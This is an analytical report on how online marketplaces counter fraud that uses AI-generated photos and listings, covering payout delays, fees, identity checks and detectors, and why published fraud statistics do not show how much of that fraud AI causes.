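Amazon told sellers in September 2025 that it would extend its standard payout delay to those not yet subject to it (Steiner, 2025). From 12 March 2026, they too would wait until seven days after delivery for their money. The notice, which Seller_ir2sdQjTkfjTh posted in *DD+7 March 12, 2026*, describes the change as "in line with your feedback", a claim disputed in many of the 139 replies. One reply was from a seller with more than ten years on Amazon and, by their own account, an excellent record. Another was a question about what happens when a parcel arrives but the carrier never scans it.

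A seller with $1,000 of sales a day and a five-day delivery time always has about $12,000 on hold. At 10% interest, borrowing that much costs $1,200 a year, or 0.3% of sales. A large business will hardly notice, but a small seller who can't borrow may be unable to buy new stock.

Etsy varies its payout delays by risk. Its reserves, which hold back a percentage of each sale, at first mostly affected sellers who had been trading for less than 90 days, according to ChannelX's *Etsy payment account reserve introduced* (2021). Etsy later listed other reasons for a reserve, including a sudden jump in orders, missing tracking information and a rise in refunds. Sellers with its Star Seller badge are exempt. In 2022, money from most reserved orders became available within two weeks on average.

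Simply Business reports that many shops had to wait 45 days for their money instead of until the next working day, because their customers wouldn't pay for tracked post. Someone who sells $3 greeting cards can't easily add tracking that costs more than the card. Payment companies can hold reserves for even longer. PayPal's *The why and what of account reserves* gives the example of a 90-day reserve, which releases the first day's takings on day 91.

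None of these companies says how much fraud the delays prevent. The delays probably work well against shops that never ship anything, since their buyers complain quickly. They don't prevent false refund claims by buyers, and may make it easier to pay those claims out of the seller's money. Exempting trusted sellers is fair to honest ones, but it makes trusted accounts more valuable to thieves.

### Fees and limits for newcomers

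Etsy may charge a one-time fee to open a shop. Its policy used to give the amount as $15, but Value Added Resource's *Etsy Moves to Variable Shop Setup Fee In Unannounced Policy Update* reports that the company later removed the figure. Etsy also charges 20 cents for each listing, which lasts four months or until the item sells. A shop that posts 5,000 generated listings pays $1,000 in listing fees, eight times what the pictures would cost at OpenAI's prices, so the listing fee discourages bulk posting more than the price of the pictures does.

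A new Etsy seller with three $60 lamps would pay $15.60 before selling anything. Friedman and Resnick saw this problem with charging for new identities. A refundable deposit would cost honest sellers less, but they would still need the cash at the start. Etsy doesn't appear to have published how many fraudulent shops its fee keeps out. Investors noticed that the fee would also bring in revenue, so Etsy has a reason to keep it even if it doesn't reduce fraud.

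Limits on new accounts don't require any cash. If a marketplace lets a new seller take only $500 of orders before the first payout, a fraudster who hopes to collect $2,000 needs at least four accounts. The limit also means that an honest newcomer with a popular $60 lamp has to stop after eight sales until that payout. TikTok Shop's probation and Amazon's cap on new books work similarly. For buyers, a marketplace could require the item to be returned for an account's first few refund claims, since many platforms now approve those claims most easily.

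New sellers also have trouble telling real checks from fake ones. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes criminals who contact new Etsy sellers through Etsy's chat and pretend to verify them. They tell the seller that a $1,000 payment is only provisional, then ask the seller to cancel it. The supposed cancellation is a second real payment, so the seller loses $2,000. Each extra check for new sellers gives these criminals another believable excuse to contact them.

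### Codes and inspections

Some controls check the physical product, which a seller can't generate with AI. In Amazon's Transparency programme, a brand puts a unique code on every unit and Amazon scans it before shipping, so a counterfeiter needs valid codes as well as a convincing listing. Amazon's *Our Impact* reports that its controls blocked more than 99% of suspected infringing listings before a brand had to report them. That figure covers all of Amazon's controls, not just the codes, and excludes fakes that nobody suspected.

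eBay sends some expensive goods, including watches, trainers and trading cards, to experts before they reach the buyer. The experts can also inspect a returned item before the seller has to accept it. This makes it much harder for a buyer to edit a crease into a photo of a $200 card, or to send back a worn copy. But an inspection makes no sense for a $20 lamp, and a person who makes ten lamps a year has little use for a system of unit codes.

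### Linked accounts and shared databases

If a marketplace links accounts run by the same fraudster, it can close them all after detecting fraud on one. Suppose it detects one fraudulent attempt in five, and a fraudster spreads claims over ten accounts that cost $10 each. If the marketplace closes accounts one at a time, each lasts five attempts on average, so the fraudster spends $2 on accounts per attempt. If it has linked all ten and closes them together after the first detection, the whole group lasts five attempts on average, and the cost rises to $20 per attempt. The false refund claims in the earlier example brought in $3.95 each before account costs, so the scheme would then lose money even if every undetected picture were perfect.

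Real links are rarely this clear, and someone who loses an account because of a mistaken link needs a good way to appeal. Etsy lets sellers appeal account closures, but EcommerceBytes' *Etsy to Work on Letting Sellers Appeal Listing Policy Violations* (2026) reports that in July they could appeal the removal of an individual listing only under one set of rules. Etsy hoped to cover most other cases by the end of the year.

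Companies can extend these links by sharing information. Payment companies have long used a Mastercard list of merchants whose accounts another company has closed. Entries stay on the list for five years. In 2023 Amazon and other companies launched the Anti-Counterfeiting Exchange to share information about confirmed counterfeiters. Amazon said at the time that it had already found hundreds of accounts whose owners had also tried to sell elsewhere. That shows fraudsters move between marketplaces, but it doesn't measure how many of them the exchange stops.

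Sharing also spreads mistakes. Suppose ten marketplaces each wrongly list one honest seller in 1,000, and all of them act on each other's lists. A seller who uses all ten has about a 1% chance of losing every account at once. Without sharing, the seller would have a similar chance of losing just one account, which would be much easier to recover from for someone who depends on online sales.

### Proof that each account belongs to a different person

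A proof-of-person credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, ideally without revealing who they are. The best-known privately run scheme, World, scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These let people prove facts about themselves, such as their age, and could support a similar check.

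If a marketplace allowed one account per credential, a fraudster would need credentials from 200 people to open 200 accounts. Amazon's experience with registration brokers suggests that many of those people could be willing to rent theirs out. But if each account lasted for five claims, the false refund scheme would become unprofitable once a credential cost more than $19.75 to rent. The rental price should rise because a person who is banned after lending out a credential can't simply enrol again. The people most likely to accept $20 are those who need it most, and they would then lose their own access to the marketplace.

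Schemes that start from official documents exclude people who have none, about 850 million worldwide by one World Bank estimate. An iris scan doesn't require documents, but people have to travel to a scanner and be willing to hand over biometric data. Brazil's data protection authority stopped World from paying people for scans in January 2025, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete data that May. No large marketplace appears to have published results from requiring such a credential, and even a perfect one wouldn't stop a real person from lying about an item they're selling.

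### Whether cheap defence cancels cheap attack

Marketplaces use AI for defence too. Amazon has used language models to look for unusual reviews, and other models to find groups of coordinated accounts. It still spent more than a billion dollars and employed thousands of people to fight counterfeits, fraud and abuse in 2024.

According to Morton's *Etsy Releases Transparency Report For 2024*, Etsy said it had made its controls 70% more accurate and precise that year and reduced false alarms. It also removed 25% fewer listings for breaking its policies. It is hard to tell how good the controls are now without knowing the starting error rate. Fewer removals could mean fewer mistakes, fewer bad listings or more that Etsy missed. Even a small error rate matters because Etsy has more than 100 million items for sale, according to its *2024 Transparency Report* (2025), so wrongly flagging 1% of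 honest listings would affect up to a million of them.

Checking claims at 5 cents each can lose money, even if each fake also costs 5 cents to make. In the example with a million claims, checking all of them costs $50,000. If staff then spend $1 on each of the 58,500 alarms and always reach the right answer, the marketplace saves $180,000 in false refunds and comes out $71,500 ahead. That gain is $1.44 for each honest buyer who was flagged, so the marketplace loses money if the delay and suspicion cost it more than that per buyer in lost business.

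| Change to the system | Cost per wrongly flagged buyer at which it stops paying |
|---|---|
| None | $1.44 |
| The AI check is free | $2.45 |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | $11.22 |

The check's accuracy therefore matters much more than its price. A fraudster loses only 5 cents and part of an account when a fake fails, while the marketplace's mistakes harm customers it wants to keep.

Running several detectors helps less than it might seem. In the test by Yu and colleagues, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors missed the same 222 of the 600 fakes. Counting an alarm from either of two detectors also combines their false alarms. When the researchers paired image detectors with general-purpose models, fewer than half of the pairs did better overall than the general-purpose model alone.

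AI gives marketplaces a clearer advantage when it examines records that fraudsters can't see or change, such as delivery scans and earlier refunds. A fraudster can make a better picture for 5 cents, but can't remove an old refund from the marketplace's database. On a large marketplace that keeps such records and uses them well, cheap AI checks probably cancel much of the benefit of cheap fakes.

A small shop may have only the photo and one order with which to judge a refund claim. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* notes that a merchant may need warehouse records, carrier data and a formal appeal to fight a false claim. It also warns against policies that prevent $30,000 of fraud but cost $100,000.

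## How much marketplace fraud can be traced to generated content

A marketplace deciding how much to spend on any of these controls would want to know how much of its fraud AI causes. No marketplace or regulator appears to have published such a figure, and most of the published numbers that sound like one measure something else.

### Three things an estimate needs

Attributing losses to AI requires a count of confirmed fraud cases, a way to tell which cases used generated content, and an estimate of how much fraud would have happened without AI.

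Suppose a marketplace confirms 10,000 false refund claims of $20 each and finds generated photos in 3,000 of them. AI was involved in $60,000 of fraud. But if 2,000 of those buyers would otherwise have damaged the item themselves or reused an old photo, AI caused only 1,000 extra claims, or $20,000 of fraud.

Identifying the generated photos is also harder than it looks. Say a detector flags 2.2% of all damage photos. The best model in the test by Yu and colleagues caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photos. At those error rates, the true share of generated photos would be

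(2.2% − 1.6%) / (60% − 1.6%) ≈ 1%

If the detector wrongly flags 2.2% of this marketplace's genuine photos instead, there may be no generated ones at all.

Published figures most often lack a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The study of Trustpilot reviews before and after new model releases attempted one, but it measured ratings rather than money. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for refund claims.

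### Attempts, blocked attempts and losses

Card fraud has some of the best official totals, and they show how much depends on what one counts. These are the British figures from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which a banking trade body compiles from its members' data:

| Fraud on UK-issued cards | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | £1,190.6 million | £1,333.3 million | +12% |
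| Lost | £592.5 million | £594.9 million | +0.4% |
| Attempted (the sum of the two) | £1,783.1 million | £1,928.2 million | +8% |
| Cases with a loss | 3.41 million | 3.78 million | +11% |

A 12% rise and no real change would both be accurate headlines. As a share of card spending, fraud fell to the lowest level in the report's ten-year table. The losses are also gross, so they include money that banks later recovered.

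About £423.5 million of the losses came from purchases made online, by phone or by post with stolen card details. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance says that criminals commonly trick cardholders into revealing one-time passcodes. Criminals could use a language model to do this, but UK Finance doesn't report how often they did, or separate marketplaces from other shops.

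Some frauds involving generated content would also look like ordinary card fraud in these totals. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted goods on fake social media profiles. When someone pays, the criminal orders the item from a real shop with a stolen card and keeps the buyer's money. The buyer receives the item and has no reason to complain. The bank records the use of a stolen card, and nobody records the model's role if one made the advert.

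### Forter's 15%

Forter sells fraud prevention to online retailers. Its chief executive, Michael Reitblat, told *WIRED* that refund claims with AI-doctored images had risen by more than 15% since the start of 2025, according to *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025). Without a starting number, we can't tell whether claims rose from 100 to 115 or from 10,000 to 11,500. The growth is also surprisingly slow for a type of fraud that was said to have just become easy.

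By May 2026, the same 15% figure referred to a rise in returns abuse of all kinds. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* (2026) reports that Forter's data showed this rise over six months, and that doctored images drove it. If 10% of abusive returns had used such images, a 15% rise in those returns would have raised the total by only 1.5%.

The article also says that more than 80% of fraud attacks on retailers now use AI. It doesn't define an attack or explain how Forter recognises AI, so the figure might include attacks in which a criminal only used a chatbot to correct an email. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) reports Forter's finding that AI-generated damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, but they could still be a small share of the total.

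Forter's most concrete evidence is a fraud ring that it says it stopped. The members bought cheap items from home and fashion retailers, generated pictures showing them broken, and received instant refunds while keeping the goods. The article values the ring at $800,000 but doesn't separate refunds paid from refunds blocked.

### The Merchant Risk Council's surveys

The often-quoted figure of 57% comes from the Merchant Risk Council's *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025). The council is a membership association for people who work in payments and fraud prevention. The figure is the share of merchants who reported increasing refund and policy abuse, so it doesn't mean that abuse rose by 57%. The next edition, the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), has a higher figure for the trend and a lower one for how many merchants experienced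 the abuse:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | October–November 2024 | November–December 2025 |
| Merchants surveyed | 1,082 | 1,278 |
| Reported a rise in refund and policy abuse | 57% | 61% |
| Experienced it in the past year | 47% | 41% |

In the 2024 edition, 48% had cited this kind of abuse, according to Digital Transactions (2024).

Question wording probably explains much of why more merchants reported a rise in abuse than reported any abuse. When the 2026 survey listed specific tricks, such as false claims that goods never arrived, only 3% of merchants said they had suffered none of them. The definition is also unclear. The report describes refund and policy abuse as misusing a cardholder's right to dispute a payment, which would exclude a buyer who asks the marketplace for a refund, yet its list of tricks includes late returns.

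The fall from 47% to 41% isn't good evidence of less abuse either. The report doesn't mark it as statistically significant. The council had also raised Europe's share of the sample by 12 percentage points, and European merchants report less of this abuse than average. Fewer merchants said they monitored refunds and disputes for fraud, so some may have noticed less of it.

Only 27% of the council's own members reported a rise, but just 63 of the fraud professionals surveyed were members. Two Visa businesses that sell payment and dispute services co-sponsored the research.

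The survey had no question about how many refund claims contained generated images. The most common trick, reported by 52% of merchants, was claiming that goods never arrived, which usually doesn't require a picture.

### Estimates of fraudulent returns

In the United States, the usual figure is that 9% of returns are fraudulent. It comes from the *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), by the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns, a company that processes returns and sells ways to catch fraudulent ones. The report surveyed 358 professionals at merchants with revenue of at least $500 million, and the 9% is the average estimate among merchants that track return fraud. It excludes returns by customers who wear clothes and send them back, or who order several sizes to try on.

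*AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* (Knutsson, 2025) reports that return fraud costs retailers $76.5 billion a year. That is almost exactly 9% of the $849.9 billion in returns that the National Retail Federation projected for 2025, so the figure appears to come from multiplying total returns by a fraud rate rather than from counting losses. The figure counts the full value of every fraudulent return as a loss, even if the merchant refuses the refund or gets back something it can sell.

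Other estimates differ widely. Briefly's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* gives 14% and more than $100 billion. *Fraud in Europe 2026* (Stefants, 2026) cites an estimate of $44 billion for all e-commerce fraud worldwide in 2024, well below the $76.5 billion for American returns alone. The American figure includes goods bought in shops, but the two estimates must also be based on very different definitions of fraud.

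Some British coverage has reported suspected fraud as losses. ReBound Returns, a returns company, found £29 million of "potentially fraudulent" returns over 11 months, according to Singsit (2026). The article's headline, *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud*, presents this amount as losses, as does Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026).

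None of these estimates separates fraud that used AI from other fraud. The tricks American merchants ranked were mostly physical, such as returning a box of rocks, a counterfeit or fewer items than claimed.

### Admiral's 71%

Insurers face a similar problem because they also pay claims based on photos. The British insurer Admiral detected 71% more fraud in motor, home and travel claims in one year, worth £86.8 million in total, according to Insurance News' *‘Amateurish’ AI images a feature of exaggerated claims*.

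Like Amazon's counts of blocked sellers, Admiral's £86.8 million figure depends on how much fraud the company detects as well as how much occurs. If Admiral caught 60% of false claims instead of 35%, the figure would rise by 71% with no change in the amount of fraud. Admiral presumably also refused to pay many of the claims it detected, so the figure doesn't measure its losses.

The article doesn't give the number of claims that involved AI. Its examples include photos of damaged luggage taken from the internet and a staged crash with nobody in the car. Admiral says many of the doctored images are amateurish, but that may be true only of the ones it catches.

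### Other reasons for abuse to rise

Refund abuse could have increased without AI for several reasons:

- **Easy refunds.** Reitblat says the biggest retailers avoid waiting for returned goods because they fear losing genuine customers. Forter also blames increasingly flexible policies.
- **Household finances.** In the Merchant Risk Council's 2026 survey, some merchants blamed inflation for growing misuse by their own customers, especially in North America.
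- **Organised refund services.** Professionals help customers get false refunds for a share of the money, as George (2026), in *AI-powered refund abuse and dispute fraud*, describes. Happy Returns traced nearly one in five fraudulent orders in its 2026 data to organised networks, according to the National Retail Federation (2026).
- **Better reporting.** The Merchant Risk Council thinks its members may report more kinds of fraud partly because they are better at detecting them.
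- **More sales and refunds.** FF News reports an 18.1% annual rise in retail refunds worldwide. If the share of false ones stayed the same, their number would also rise by 18.1%, more than Forter's 15%.

Merchants blame other causes more often than AI for increases in misuse by customers. Among those who saw an increase, 39% blamed people learning to "game the system", 35% blamed their own growing sales, and about 30% blamed newer tools and tactics, including customers who use AI to misrepresent what they received.

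These causes can also reinforce each other, in which case even perfect data wouldn't give AI a single share. Suppose a shop would receive this many false claims in four situations:

| | Strict refund policy | Easy refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 200 |
| With AI | 120 | 400 |

Claims at a hypothetical shop rise from 100 to 400 after it relaxes its policy and AI generation becomes available. AI accounts for 200 of the added claims if the policy changed first, but only 20 if AI came first. The shop could reasonably attribute most of the increase to either change, and it could reverse much of the increase by tightening its policy.

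### The case that AI's effect is already large

The most suggestive figures come from Signifyd (2026), another company that sells fraud protection. Claims that an item was "not as described" rose by 49% in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while customer fraud and abuse as a whole rose by 9%. One would expect this gap if fake photos were spreading, because photos can support "not as described" claims. But honest buyers also make these claims, and generated listings give them more reason to, as when a listing shows stained glass and the buyer receives painted plastic.

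Jordan Shamir, who runs the fraud-prevention company Yofi, told Modern Retail (2026) that AI-made claims had gone from rare to daily across its merchants. Yofi works with thousands of brands, so a few AI-made claims a day would fit that description but still be a tiny share of all claims.

A stronger argument is that fraud totals undercount generated content. Detectors miss many small edits, and marketplaces approve some low-value claims without anyone looking at the photo. A buyer who gets $20 this way may never be counted. AI can also help with frauds that merchants classify as physical. EMARKETER's *AI is both helping and hindering retailers’ battle against fraud* mentions fake receipts for returns that customers never dropped off.

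Surveys of shoppers are weak evidence of how much fraud involves generated content. George reports that 65% of 6,200 consumers think AI has made false refund claims easier, but this doesn't measure how many people make them. EMARKETER cites a finding by Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, that roughly half of consumers use AI to help prepare return or refund claims. Riskified's *The new returns reality* acknowledges that some of them are only explaining a legitimate complaint more clearly.

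### The case that it is still small

Confirmed cases are few and mostly small. The durian fraud in Hengshan was worth about $2,300, and even Forter's $800,000 ring is only about 0.001% of the $76.5 billion estimate. This comparison probably understates AI's role, because most false claims never lead to an investigation.

Broad fraud totals don't show a surge either. UK card losses were flat in 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, although better blocking could be hiding a rise in attempts. Britain's Open Banking (2026), which covers payments made directly from bank accounts, reports that firms see fraud becoming more sophisticated rather than changing fundamentally. In *NRF finds shoplifting stabilizing as online fraud grows* (Howland, 2026), loss-prevention specialists at more than 60 large retailers named phone and gift card scams and cargo theft among their top concerns. AI may help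 with some of the phone scams, but those scams aren't false refund claims.

Both cases can be partly right, because photo-based refund claims are a small part of marketplace fraud and AI could multiply them without visibly changing the total. The evidence fits that explanation better than Forter's claim that AI is behind most attacks, but it is too weak to estimate AI's share as a percentage.

### What marketplaces could publish

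Marketplaces hold much of the missing data. George lists information that merchants already have, including each customer's refund rate, the age of the account and the time between delivery and claim. A marketplace also has the photos, its decisions, the appeals and often the results of inspecting returned goods. Public figures on refused sellers and blocked reviews include none of this, and consumer bodies that count complaints can't supply it.

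A marketplace could estimate the share of damage claims that are false by picking 2,000 at random each month and paying to get the items back. At $9 per return, this would cost $18,000 a month. If 5% of the claims were false, the margin of error would be about one percentage point either way. Some people making false claims would drop the claim or break the item before returning it, so the marketplace would have to report abandoned claims separately and treat the result as a minimum.

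A marketplace could measure how often an AI-image detector wrongly flags photos from before 2022, then use the detector to look for generated photos among claims it has found to be false. To estimate how much fraud would have occurred without AI, it could track false claims before and after the release of a better image editor, separating claims that require a photo from those that don't. If false claims rose only where a photo was required, AI would be a likely cause.

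Companies have reasons to keep such results private. A high fraud rate would embarrass them, and details of which claims succeed would help fraudsters. But a marketplace could wait six months and then publish separate monthly totals for refunds paid, refused and recovered without revealing much about its current rules.
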